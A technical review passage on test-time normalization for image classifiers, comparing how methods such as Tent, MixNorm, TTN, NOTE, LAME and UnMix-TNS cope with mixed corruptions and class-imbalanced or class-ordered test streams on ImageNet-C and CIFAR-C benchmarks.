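| −2 | Half shifted by +2 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| +2 | Half shifted by −2 | 84% | 41% |

New statistics restore the normal rate when all images have the same shift, but in the mixed batches no image returns to it. For an image with a shift of +1, the rate drops from far too high to far too low, because the images in its batch with a shift of +3 make the correction too large. An image with a shift of −2 ends up even further below the normal rate than before.

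Differences in scale cause a similar problem. If one corruption halves the activations in a channel and another doubles them, an evenly mixed batch has a variance of about 2.1. After normalization, the first group has a standard deviation of 0.34 and the second 1.37, whereas each would have a standard deviation of 1 if normalized separately.

A larger batch makes the estimates of the mean and variance more accurate, but it doesn't bring each image's shift closer to the average shift. *Adapt in the Wild* tested Tent on a mixture of 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, using a ResNet-50 with BN and batches of 32 to 1,024 images. Accuracy generally rose with batch size but stayed below the average accuracy from adapting to each corruption separately. At severity 3, accuracy fell at the largest batch sizes, probably because they left Tent with too few updates.

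### The two controls from 2020

Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C and repeated their test without using any source statistics. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the true class is not among its first five:

| ResNet-50 | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| BN, source statistics | 61.1% | 40.8% |
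| BN, new statistics | 60.9% | 40.3% |
| Group normalization | 57.3% | 36.0% |
| Fixup | 56.8% | 35.4% |

Full adaptation improved the same architecture's accuracy by 11.5 points when the corruptions were kept separate, but by only 0.2 points when they were shuffled together. Shuffling also reversed the ranking, because the networks with group normalization and Fixup process each image independently and so lose no accuracy in a mixed batch.

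Nado and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in the same year. They mixed 5 or 19 corruption types, at several severities, in batches of 500 images. Mixing made prediction-time BN less effective, but its calibration was still better than that of the source statistics, even with all 19 types present. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Schneider and colleagues | Nado and colleagues |
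|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C |
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 |
| Mixture | All corruptions and severities, shuffled | 5 or 19 corruption types at several severities |
| Main measure | Share of images misclassified | Calibration |
| Effect of new statistics | Error 0.2 points lower | Better calibration |

These results are consistent because calibration can improve without any change in accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 39% of corrupted images correctly with an average confidence of 50%. If its average confidence falls to 42% while it still classifies the same images correctly, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 11 points to 3.

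Mixing corruptions in a batch could plausibly make predictions less confident. Different shifts increase the batch variance, and dividing by a larger standard deviation pulls activations toward zero. In the last BN layers, this would make the class scores more alike. Nado and colleagues compare the division in BN to temperature scaling with a temperature that adjusts to each batch, but they did not test whether this scaling explains their result on mixed batches.

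They plot accuracy but give no numbers to compare with the 0.2 points from Schneider and colleagues. Later tests suggest the answer depends heavily on the benchmark.

### Later tests of accuracy

Jiang and colleagues filled each batch of 64 images with all 15 corruptions at severity 5. They used a separate ResNet-50 for each benchmark and measured these accuracies:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
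|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 57.4% | 28.6% | 25.6% |
| New statistics | 62.0% | 32.1% | 18.7% |
| Tent | 62.8% | 31.6% | 18.5% |

New statistics still helped on the small images but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.9 points. Even when mixed batches alternated with single-corruption ones, accuracy on ImageNet-C was only 23.4% with new statistics, compared with 25.8% with the source statistics. These ImageNet-C results are worse than the tiny gain that Schneider and colleagues found, probably in part because they included mild severities, where corruptions shift the activations less and so differ less from one another.

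It is unclear why CIFAR images tolerate mixing better. Distorted images may be easier to classify when there are only ten classes instead of 1,000, although CIFAR-100-C has 100 classes and still shows a gain. The corruptions may also cause more similar shifts on small images, in which case recomputing the normalization statistics could remove the shared part of the shift even from a mixed batch.

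The network's training matters too. Hu, Uzunbas and colleagues (2021), in *MixNorm*, compared Tent's error on separate corruptions with its error on a shuffled mixture, all at severity 5:

| Network and benchmark | Batch size | Separate corruptions | Mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10-C | 200 | 18.6% | 33.1% |
| WideResNet-40, CIFAR-10-C | 200 | 12.1% | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 64 | 62.7% | 86.1% |

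Mixing added 14.5 points to the error of one CIFAR network but only 4.4 to that of the other. *TTN* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) also used a WideResNet-40, from the paper that introduced AugMix. A network trained to resist distortion should be less affected by each corruption. The shifts in a batch would then vary less, and by the formula above, the remaining offsets would be smaller. In *TTN*'s test of this network, the error with new statistics rose only from 14.5% on separate corruptions to 15.0% on mixed ones, still below the 18.3% error without adaptation.

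### MixNorm: a running average and the image's own statistics

Hu and colleagues designed MixNorm to work without large batches from a single distribution. It combines two estimates for each channel. The first is a running average that starts at the source statistics and moves slightly toward each new test image:

$$\mu_{\text{run}} \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\mu_{\text{run}} + \tau\,\mu_{\text{image}}$$

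The second comes from the current image and one randomly cropped and possibly flipped copy of it. MixNorm gives this local estimate a weight $m$, so the layer normalizes with the mean

$$\mu = (1-m)\,\mu_{\text{run}} + m\,\mu_{\text{local}}$$

and combines the variances in the same way. The method needs no training data and no labels for its updates, but the network must process an extra copy of every image.

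In a shuffled stream, the running average can remove only the shift that the corruptions share, while the local estimate removes part of what is specific to each image. With $m=0.2$, a remaining shift of 2 would fall to 1.6, before any change in scale. A larger $m$ would remove more of the corruption, but also more of the channel's average level, which helps identify the object.

Hu and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on mixed CIFAR-10-C:

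| Statistics | Error |
|---|---|
| Source statistics | 50.5% |
| Running average only | 38.5% |
| Image and its copy only | 68.7% |
| Running average with 20% from the image and its copy | 32.0% |

The running average alone provides about two thirds of the gain, so the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C must shift this network's activations partly in the same direction. But the starting error of 50.5% is well above the 43.5% that *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* reports for an unadapted network of apparently the same kind, averaged over the same corruptions at the same severity. Shuffling cannot change an unadapted network's predictions, so the two set-ups must differ in some other way, and the gain of 18.5 points may be overstated.

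MixNorm's error stays at about 32% for every batch size. Tent's error on the same mixture is 33.1% with batches of 200 images, 39.4% with batches of 5, and 89.7% with single images. MixNorm's main advantage is therefore that it works with small batches, and *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* presents it as a method for that setting. A variant that updates the running average from whole batches reaches 30.3% error with batches of 200.

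On mixed ImageNet-C, MixNorm has an error of 78.9%, compared with 86.1% for Tent at a batch size of 64. Hu and colleagues give no unadapted score for this test, but Mehrbod and colleagues report an error of 80.6% for an unadapted ResNet-50 at the same severity, with Gaussian blur added to the corruptions. Most of MixNorm's lead over Tent therefore seems to come from avoiding the increase in error that Tent causes.

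For mixed ImageNet-C, Hu and colleagues set $\tau$ to one millionth and $m$ to 0.05. With $\tau$ that small, 50,000 test images replace only about 5% of the source statistics, so the network runs on almost unchanged statistics. For separate corruptions, they used a $\tau$ 1,000 times as large. To choose between these settings, an operator would have to know in advance whether the incoming images will share a corruption. Hu and colleagues also chose their settings on Gaussian noise, one of the test corruptions, although ImageNet-C has four held-out corruptions for this purpose.

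### TTN: a learned blend for each channel

Schneider and colleagues' blend gives the test batch the same weight in every channel. Lim and colleagues learn a separate weight $\alpha$ for each channel and call the method test-time normalization (TTN). For batch statistics $\hat\mu_t$ and $\hat\sigma_t^2$ and source statistics $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$, the layer uses

$$\bar\mu = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_s + \alpha\,\hat\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_s^2 + \alpha\,\hat\sigma_t^2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(\hat\mu_t-\mu_s\right)^2$$

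The last term accounts for the distance between the two means, which Schneider and colleagues' formula leaves out.

TTN needs labeled training images and an extra round of training before deployment, which leaves the network's own weights unchanged. The procedure has two stages:

1. The program alters each training image to imitate a shift. It then compares how the clean and altered versions would change each channel's scale and shift if the network were training on them. Channels where the two gradients point in different directions are sensitive to the shift and start with a larger $\alpha$.
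2. It trains the values of $\alpha$ to classify altered training images correctly, with a penalty for moving far from the starting values.

After that, $\alpha$ stays fixed, and running TTN takes about as much compute as using new statistics. The learned weights are larger in early layers than in deep ones. Lim and colleagues explain that corruptions mostly change style, which mainly affects the early layers, whereas deep layers represent content, for which the source statistics remain suitable.

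Lim and colleagues tested one set of weights per benchmark under all conditions, at severity 5. The errors were:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, separate, batch of 200 | CIFAR-10-C, mixed, batch of 200 | CIFAR-100-C, mixed, batch of 200 | CIFAR-100-C, mixed, single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 18.3% | 18.3% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| New statistics | 14.5% | 15.0% | 39.9% | 98.9% |
| Schneider and colleagues' blend | 12.2% | 12.6% | 36.9% | 44.3% |
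| TTN | 11.7% | 12.2% | 36.2% | 55.5% |

TTN does best with large batches, but the simple blend provides most of the improvement without labels or extra training. On mixed CIFAR-10-C, blending lowers the error by 2.4 points compared with new statistics alone, and learning the weights lowers it by another 0.5. With single images from CIFAR-100-C, TTN does worse than the unadapted network because its weights do not adjust to the batch size. Averaged over six batch sizes from 1 to 200, the simple blend has a lower error than TTN on mixed CIFAR-100-C (40.2% versus 42.0%) and nearly the same error on mixed CIFAR-10-C.

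These CIFAR results come from a network that already tolerates mixing well. MixNorm without updates to the affine parameters had 18.8% error on mixed CIFAR-10-C with a WideResNet-40, slightly above the 18.3% that Lim and colleagues measured without adaptation. Updating the affine parameters lowered MixNorm's error to 16.0%.

Lim and colleagues also tested TTN on street photographs without artificial corruption. They trained a network on Cityscapes, a set of labeled German street scenes, to assign every pixel to a class such as road or car, then applied it to photographs from other collections, two at a time. On Mapillary, whose images differ from Cityscapes in camera, weather and region, the average overlap between predicted and true areas was 54.4% with source statistics, 47.6% with new statistics and 56.9% with TTN. Because two such photographs can differ from each other as well as from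 the training set, these batches are closer to mixed batches than to ImageNet-C batches. TTN is less reliable when the classes are unevenly mixed, and when images are sorted by class it does worse than the unadapted network, except in batches of one image.

### Separate statistics for similar images

If a program could sort a batch by corruption, it could give each group its own mean and variance. Jiang and colleagues attempt this without corruption labels in a method called FIND. At each BN layer, FIND computes the average value of every channel for each image and links the image to the one with the most similar averages. Images linked directly or through other images form a group. The layer then normalizes each group with a blend of 80% source statistics and 20% group statistics.

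In the example with shifts of −2 and +2, perfect grouping would reduce each shift from 2 to 1.6 without shrinking the signal. Recomputing the statistics over the whole batch would still leave each half offset by twice its own standard deviation. FIND's correction is modest, but it can accumulate over many layers. Groups in a real batch are small and unlikely to contain a representative mix of classes, so Jiang and colleagues rely mostly on the source statistics.

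On mixed batches of 64 images, FIND raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from the unadapted network's 25.6% to 29.2%, while new statistics lowered it to 18.7%. On CIFAR-10-C, FIND reached 71.5%, 14 points above the unadapted network. When Jiang and colleagues replaced FIND's way of forming groups with each of seven standard clustering methods, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell to between 24.7% and 26.7%, about the level of the unadapted network.

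FIND requires no extra training, data or labels. In the paper's test, it took 0.21 seconds per batch, compared with 0.07 for new statistics and 0.17 for Tent. A faster version uses the first few batches to identify which layers need separate groups. It took 0.15 seconds and reached 30.3% on ImageNet-C.

### MixTTA and conflicting updates

Mixed batches cause a second problem for methods that minimize entropy. Even if a network normalizes each image separately, all the images contribute to one update of the affine parameters. Jiang and colleagues found that gradients from different corruptions conflict and keep the updates from settling, whereas adaptation to a single corruption remained stable for more than 1,000 steps.

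Recent repairs often concern networks without BN. *MoETTA* (2025), which calls mixed batches more realistic than the usual single-distribution setting, builds a mixture of experts into layer normalization, a method that normalizes each image on its own. In June 2026, Jung, Kim and Lee (2026), in *MixTTA*, proposed a different change to the normalization layer. Affine parameters scale and shift each channel separately, but corruption also alters the relations between channels. MixTTA therefore adds a term that lets channels influence one another:

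$$y = \gamma \odot x + (AB)^{\top}x + \beta$$

Here $x$ contains the normalized values of all channels, and $\gamma \odot x$ multiplies each by its own scale. The matrix $A$ has only four columns and $B$ only four rows, which limits how many ways the channels can mix. When Jung and colleagues allowed unrestricted mixing, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

In principle, such a term can correct images differently within one batch. Suppose a second channel responds only to the corruption, rising by 2 in half the images and falling by 2 in the rest. Subtracting it from the first channel removes the correct shift from each image, which no single scale and shift for the first channel could do. But entropy minimization is not guaranteed to find the right combination.

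MixTTA needs no source data, labels or training before deployment. It learns $A$ and $B$ from the test images, together with the affine parameters. It added about 4% to the running time of the two methods that Jung and colleagues timed. Two safeguards keep the new term from duplicating the ordinary scales and from concentrating its updates in a single direction, which otherwise led to collapse.

Jung and colleagues added MixTTA to Tent, EATA and three later methods based on entropy: SAR, which favors parameters where small changes have little effect on the entropy; DeYO, which also considers whether a prediction depends on the object's shape; and ReCAP, which measures confidence over a region around each image's features. The accuracies on ImageNet-C at severity 5 were:

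| Network and method | Separate corruptions | Mixed corruptions | Mixed, with MixTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unadapted | 31.6% | 31.6% | – |
| Transformer, Tent | 51.2% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| Transformer, EATA | 61.7% | 56.3% | 61.1% |
| Transformer, SAR | 56.7% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| Transformer, DeYO | 63.8% | 59.7% | 62.5% |
| Transformer, ReCAP | 64.0% | 60.1% | 62.4% |
| ResNet, unadapted | 31.4% | 31.4% | – |
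| ResNet, Tent | 28.8% | 14.1% | 10.5% |
| ResNet, EATA | 45.5% | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| ResNet, SAR | 37.2% | 37.5% | 38.3% |
| ResNet, DeYO | 45.3% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| ResNet, ReCAP | 46.8% | 42.1% | 43.2% |

Poor batch statistics cannot explain the losses in the mixed setting, because the transformer uses layer normalization and the ResNet uses group normalization. Tent falls far below the unadapted network on both architectures, while SAR loses no accuracy. The more selective methods stay well above the unadapted network even without MixTTA, which suggests that the choice of update rule matters more in this setting than mixing between channels.

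On mixed corruptions, MixTTA improves nine of the ten combinations by 0.8 to 10.7 points. The tenth, Tent on the ResNet, drops by 3.6 points, but results varied so much between runs that this may be due to chance. Even with MixTTA, Tent stays below the unadapted network on both architectures. Jung and colleagues did not test networks with BN, where a mixed batch would also distort the statistics before MixTTA's term could act on them.

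## Batches with an unusual mix of classes

A traffic camera may record almost nothing but cars for an hour, and a specialist clinic may scan mostly patients with the same disease. Even if all the images in such a batch share one corruption, or have none, the unusual mix of classes makes their normalization statistics differ from the source statistics. Test-batch normalization removes this difference along with any shift caused by corruption, and so removes information needed to recognize the class.

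### How class proportions shift the mean

Burns and Steinhardt illustrate the problem with a single feature and two equally common classes. The feature's values are normally distributed with variance 1, around −2 for the first class and +2 for the second. A classifier that checks the sign gets about 2.3% of images wrong. Now suppose 7/8 of the test images come from the first class, while the images within each class look the same as before. The mean of the feature falls from 0 to

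$$\tfrac{7}{8}(-2)+\tfrac{1}{8}(2) = -1.5$$

To restore a mean of 0, the layer adds 1.5 to every value. The first class is now centered on −0.5, so 31% of its images fall on the wrong side of zero. The second class moves to +3.5, where errors are very rare. The total error is

$$\tfrac{7}{8}(0.309)+\tfrac{1}{8}(0.0002) \approx 0.27$$

Restoring the variance as well would stretch the values but leave their signs unchanged, so the error would still be 27%. The damage grows with the share of the first class:

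| Share of the first class | Mean before correction | Center of the first class afterwards | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −2 | 2.3% |
| 75% | −1 | −1 | 12% |
| 87.5% | −1.5 | −0.5 | 27% |
| 100% | −2 | 0 | 50% |

Without adaptation, the error would be 2.3% in every row. If a corruption lowered every value in a balanced test set by 1.5, the mean would also be −1.5, and adding 1.5 would be the right correction. The layer makes the same correction to the mean in both cases.

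This correction adds 1.5 to every value, which has the same effect as moving the decision boundary from 0 to −1.5. With the changed proportions, that is the wrong direction. A classifier that took the new proportions into account would move the boundary to about +0.49, which favors the common class, and would get only 1.4% of images wrong.

The class that dominates a batch therefore suffers most. Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, confirmed this by computing the statistics from a single CIFAR-10 class and then measuring accuracy on all ten. Accuracy dropped sharply for the class that supplied the statistics, while other classes lost less or improved slightly. They attribute this to how images are represented near the end of a trained network, where each class forms a tight cluster and the clusters lie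 in roughly perpendicular directions. Subtracting the mean of one cluster moves that class toward its decision boundary but hardly moves the others relative to theirs.

### Tests with few classes, and the role of depth

To test this on real images, Burns and Steinhardt adapted a network to images from only some of the CIFAR-10-C classes, while still allowing it to predict any of the ten. Accuracy fell as they removed classes, and with only one class left it was below 50%. Vianna and colleagues found a larger drop with a ResNet-26 and batches of 500 images from one class. On clean images, using the new statistics lowered accuracy from 95.0% to about 20%.

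Most of this damage occurs in the deep layers. When Burns and Steinhardt left the last 16 of the network's 37 BN layers unadapted, accuracy stayed high even with a single class. Leaving the first layers unadapted instead did not help. As with TTN, the likely reason is that deep layers represent content, which differs between classes. The results on TinyImageNet-C were similar, but the difference between leaving early and late layers unadapted was smaller.

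Adapting only the early layers should still correct much of the corruption, since Benz and colleagues found that adapting the front third of a ResNet-50 provided most of the gain on CIFAR-10-C. Vianna and colleagues tested this by adapting their network only up to a chosen layer. On noisy images with all classes present, stopping somewhere between layers 8 and 15 gave much higher accuracy than no adaptation. With few classes, it was much better than full adaptation and often better than none. But the best stopping point is hard to know in advance.

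### Lasting label shift and class-ordered streams

Under a lasting label shift, the whole test set has different class proportions from the training set. A class-ordered stream has the usual proportions overall, but images of the same class arrive close together, as in video. Collecting more images helps with a class-ordered stream because the sample eventually includes every class, but under a lasting shift a larger sample still has the same unusual proportions.

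Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the effect of a lasting shift by keeping progressively fewer images from each class of CIFAR-10-C. When the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, it made up about 40% of the test set. Accuracy with new statistics was 85.2% on balanced classes, 79.0% at a ratio of 10 to 1 and 67.0% at 100 to 1. The unadapted network stayed at about 71% throughout, so the new statistics raised accuracy by more than 13 points on balanced classes but lowered it by about 4 points at 100 to 1.

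Imbalance does this harm only when the class mix differs from that of the training data. In *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with a class ratio of 100 to 1 and tested it on corrupted images with a ratio of 50 to 1. Recomputing the normalization statistics on the test data raised accuracy from 56.8% to 78.6% when the same classes were common in both sets, but lowered it from 33.9% to 25.2% when the common classes in training were the rare ones in the test.

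Class-ordered streams can do more damage, because a single batch may contain only one or two classes. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) describes how, under entropy minimization, several batches of one class also push the decision boundary further and further away from that class. By the time another class arrives, the boundary may have moved past it, so the network assigns its images to the first class. In one of the paper's tests, accuracy collapsed at two of three learning rates, but the entropy curves did not clearly show it, so an operator without labels would not have noticed.

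Gong, Jeong and colleagues (*NOTE*, 2022) compared shuffled and class-ordered versions of the same corrupted images, using a ResNet-18, batches of 64 and the highest corruption severity. They drew the order of the CIFAR images from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions, and sorted the ImageNet-C images by class. The table gives the error rates. The last two rows are LAME, a method from Boudiaf and colleagues that changes only the network's predictions, and NOTE, Gong and colleagues' own method.

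| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, ordered | CIFAR-100-C, shuffled | CIFAR-100-C, ordered | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 42.3% | 42.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| New statistics | 21.6% | 73.4% | 46.6% | 65.0% | 76.0% | 96.9% |
| Running average | 21.7% | 63.6% | 46.5% | 49.6% | 75.9% | 89.0% |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% | 40.3% | 66.9% | 76.0% | 96.9% |
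| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% | 68.8% | 63.3% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 70.3% | 80.6% |

With new statistics, changing only the order of the images in CIFAR-10-C more than tripled the error. Gong and colleagues found the same problem in recorded data. On consecutive frames from a car's camera with artificial rain added, new statistics raised the error from 12.3% to 35.4%. Errors also rose by about six percentage points on each of two sets of readings from wearable sensors and smartphones.

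### NOTE: correcting each image and balancing the memory

NOTE uses a modified layer, instance-aware batch normalization (IABN), that corrects the source statistics separately for each image. Let $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ be a channel's source mean and standard deviation, and $\mu_i$ the mean over the channel's $L$ positions in the current image. With $d=\mu_i-\mu_s$, the layer uses the mean

$$\mu = \mu_s + \operatorname{sign}(d)\,\max\!\left(|d|-\frac{4\sigma_s}{\sqrt{L}},\,0\right)$$

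and corrects the variance in a similar way. The layer thus ignores small deviations, which may simply reflect what the image shows, and corrects only the part of a large deviation that exceeds the threshold. In a channel with a source mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and 64 positions, the threshold is 0.5. An image with a mean of 0.3 gets no correction, while for an image with a mean of 2 the layer subtracts 1.5.

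NOTE also updates the stored statistics and the affine parameters, but it uses a memory of 64 past images instead of the latest batch. Once the memory is full, a new image from a less common predicted class replaces a random image from the most common class. A new image from the most common class can replace only an image of the same class, with a probability chosen to keep early and late images equally represented. After every 64 test images, NOTE updates the statistics from the memory and takes one entropy minimization step.

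Both parts helped on class-ordered CIFAR-10-C. The error was 24.6% with IABN alone, 27.5% with the memory and ordinary BN, and 21.1% with both. Balancing the memory by predicted class mattered less. A memory that sampled past images at random had an error of 20.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.2% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 21.1% and 47.0% for NOTE. This would be expected when the stream is balanced overall, because a random sample of its past then contains all the classes. Balancing should matter more under a lasting shift in the class mix. In Jang and Chung's test, NOTE's accuracy fell by only two points, from 81.8% to 79.8%, as the class ratio rose from 1 to 100.

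Gong and colleagues built IABN into the network before training, so operators cannot expect the same results from adding NOTE to an existing BN network. Park and colleagues found IABN very sensitive to the width of its threshold. NOTE's memory stores test images, which privacy rules may forbid, and it helps only if those images have the same corruption as the new ones.

Later methods use variations of a balanced memory. *BP-TTA* (2026) uses one to rebalance each incoming batch when the corruption also changes over time, and Hwang and colleagues keep one past image per predicted class to limit changes that would harm absent classes. *pFedBBN* (2025) stores statistics instead of images. It keeps a running mean and variance for each predicted class and averages them with equal weight. In Burns and Steinhardt's example, the class means of −2 and +2 would average to 0 whatever the class proportions,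 so the layer would make no false correction. If a corruption lowered both classes by 1.5, the average would be −1.5 and the layer would correct it. However, this requires most predicted labels to be correct, which is difficult when corruption is severe.

### LAME: changing predictions instead of parameters

LAME (Laplacian Adjusted Maximum-likelihood Estimation) leaves both the statistics and the weights of the network unchanged. It adjusts the predicted probabilities so that images with similar features get similar labels. Let $q_{ik}$ be the network's probability that image $i$ belongs to class $k$, and let $w_{ij}$ measure how similar the features of images $i$ and $j$ are. LAME looks for new probabilities $z$ that minimize

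$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(z_i\,\|\,q_i)-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,z_i^{\top}z_j$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes moving away from the original predictions, and the second rewards agreement between similar images. The program starts from the original predictions and repeats the update

$$z_{ik}\;\propto\;q_{ik}\exp\Bigl(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jk}\Bigr)$$

until the probabilities settle. Suppose the network gives an image probabilities of 0.45 for cat and 0.55 for dog, but two similar images, each with a weight of 1, have 0.9 for cat. The first update multiplies the cat probability by $e^{1.8}$ and the dog probability by $e^{0.2}$. After rescaling, the image has a probability of 0.80 for cat.

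LAME works well in a class-ordered stream, where similar images in a batch probably belong to the same class. Boudiaf and colleagues found an average gain of 6.7 points over the unadapted network on such streams, and about 15 points on class-ordered ImageNetV2. On shuffled, balanced data, LAME brought no noticeable gain and sometimes a loss of about half a point. It doesn't correct features shifted by a corruption, so in Gong and colleagues' table its error on shuffled CIFAR-10-C is more than twice the error with new normalization statistics.

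LAME is also less sensitive to its settings than methods that update parameters. Boudiaf and colleagues chose each method's settings on one ResNet-50 and kept them for all later tests. Averaged over seven scenarios, including video and unusual class proportions, that network's accuracy was 52.1% without adaptation, 49.3% with new normalization statistics, 49.7% with Tent and 55.7% with LAME. On another ResNet-50, trained slightly differently, Tent's accuracy fell to 28.5%, while LAME's was 57.7%. LAME also took about half as long as Tent.

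The assumption that neighbors share a label can fail badly when there are few classes. Vianna and colleagues tested LAME on a network that detects fatty liver disease in ultrasound images. With LAME, the network classified nearly all images correctly when every patient had the disease and nearly none when every patient was healthy. Fatty livers made up 84% of the training images, and LAME seems to have spread the network's bias toward that class across the batch.

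### Averages over batches and separate components

A running average can include more classes than a single batch does. Su, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that small batches give poor statistics mainly because they contain too few classes, and less because they contain few images. Like MixNorm, their method keeps a running average of the statistics. Smaller batches get less weight, so that the average covers more of them. The method then blends this average with the source statistics in each layer. On shuffled CIFAR-10-C, its error was 20.2% with batches of 200 images and 21.1% with single images, compared with 89.8% when the statistics came from the single image alone.

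The formula that Su and colleagues use underestimates the expected number of classes in a shuffled batch, because it treats every possible set of class counts as equally likely. For a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, it gives 9.34 of the ten classes, whereas independent draws give $10(1-0.9^{128})$, which is practically ten. For two images, it gives 1.82 instead of 1.9. Su and colleagues are still right that small batches contain fewer classes.

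Su and colleagues state that their method assumes independent images, so it is not meant for class-ordered streams. A running average helps on such streams only if it covers more images than a typical run of one class. With $m=0.1$ and batches of 64, a run of 1,000 images gets about 80% of the weight, while a run of 100 gets about 15%. This may be why the running average in Gong and colleagues' table did badly on ordered CIFAR-10-C, which has 1,000 images per class, and much better on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100. Averaging over more images would make the method adjust too slowly when the corruption changes.

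In *Un-Mixing Test-Time Normalization Statistics*, Tomar, Vray and colleagues (2024) split the average into several components. Their layer, UnMix-TNS, starts with $K$ sets of means and variances scattered around the source statistics. Each new image mainly updates the components whose means resemble its own. To normalize the image, the layer blends the image's statistics into the components it resembles, then averages over all $K$. If $K$ is 16 and an image matches only one component, the image supplies 1/16 of the mean. A long run of car images therefore mostly changes the components that represent similar images, while the others preserve information from earlier images.

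Tomar and colleagues compared the layers on class-ordered streams at the highest severity, with corruptions either separate or mixed. They took the running average from RoTTA, a method for streams that change over time. The errors were:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, separate | CIFAR-100-C, separate | ImageNet-C, separate | CIFAR-10-C, mixed | CIFAR-100-C, mixed | ImageNet-C, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
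| Source statistics | 43.5% | 46.5% | 82.0% | 43.5% | 46.5% | 82.0% |
| New statistics | 76.0% | 81.6% | 83.2% | 79.2% | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| IABN | 29.1% | 55.7% | 85.0% | 29.1% | 55.7% | 85.0% |
| Running average | 54.3% | 44.6% | 71.3% | 77.3% | 82.4% | 91.1% |
| UnMix-TNS | 27.0% | 39.2% | 70.6% | 41.9% | 50.1% | 84.3% |
| LAME | 30.6% | 35.2% | 79.3% | 16.1% | 3.8% | 65.0% |

UnMix-TNS has the lowest error of the normalization methods when the corruptions are separate. With mixed corruptions, it does worse than the unadapted network on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, probably because its components must then represent differences between corruptions as well as between classes. IABN is unaffected by mixing but increases the error on two of the three benchmarks. Tomar and colleagues used standard pretrained networks, so they may have inserted IABN without retraining them.

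LAME's error of 3.8% probably reflects the class order of the stream. Pooling 15 corruptions gives 1,500 images per CIFAR-100 class instead of 100, so a batch of 64 can consist almost entirely of one class. Giving every image in the batch the same label is then nearly always right. A low error on a class-ordered benchmark can come from exploiting the order, just as a low error on ImageNet-C can depend on the shared corruption.

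Tomar and colleagues tested UnMix-TNS on two video collections, where the order is natural, after adding noise, rain or snow. UnMix-TNS lowered the average error only from 70.4% to 68.6% on one and from 81.7% to 81.1% on the other, while new statistics raised it above 90% on both. The method therefore avoided the damage from class order but corrected little of the corruption.

### Adapting only some channels

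Vianna and colleagues' own method, Hybrid-TTN, uses new statistics only in channels that are not very sensitive to class. Before deployment, the program runs labeled training images of one class at a time through the network and scores how far each channel's statistics move:

$$\text{score} = (\mu_s-\mu_c)^2+(\sigma_s-\sigma_c)^2$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation for class $c$. The channels with the highest scores keep their source statistics, and their share rises steadily from none in the first BN layer to all in the last. At test time, the method first gives every class equal weight in the scores. It then makes provisional predictions, reweights the scores by the predicted class proportions and classifies the batch again.

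On CIFAR-10 batches that contained a single class, the accuracies were:

| Method | Clean images | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| New statistics in all channels | 19.9% | 17.0% |
| Hybrid-TTN, equal class weights | 80.9% | 57.9% |
| Hybrid-TTN | 87.0% | 63.0% |
| Hybrid-TTN, true class proportions | 87.2% | 67.3% |

Choosing the channels at random, but keeping the same number in each layer, gave 73.1% on clean images. Limiting adaptation in deep layers therefore provides most of the protection, and using the scores to choose channels adds about 14 points. Hybrid-TTN still lowers accuracy on clean images by eight points. At the highest severity it beats the unadapted network on average, but results varied widely between classes and corruptions. The gap between the last two rows also grows with severity because provisional predictions become less accurate.

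Hybrid-TTN needs labeled training data before deployment and took about twice as long as using new statistics. On the liver images, it consistently outperformed the unadapted network when all patients were healthy, but when all had fatty livers, it did so only after the researchers added severe noise.

### Correcting predictions for class proportions

Park and colleagues designed their label shift adapter for networks trained on imbalanced classes. This small additional network takes the estimated class proportions of the test stream and adjusts the final features and the classifier's weights. They train it on source data before deployment, simulating the training set's class proportions, equal proportions, and the reverse of the training set's proportions. During use, they estimate the test stream's proportions from a running average of the predictions.

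In the test where common and rare classes had swapped places, the adapter raised Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 20.3% to 30.3%, still below the unadapted network's 33.9%. It worked far better with IABN, where the normalization did not depend on the skewed batch, raising accuracy from 49.7% to 71.6%. Knowing the true class proportions would have added only about one percentage point. However, the adapter reduces the proportions to a single number that describes how closely they follow the training set's ranking of classes. Very different mixtures can give the same number, so the adapter may not suit a stream dominated by one arbitrary class.

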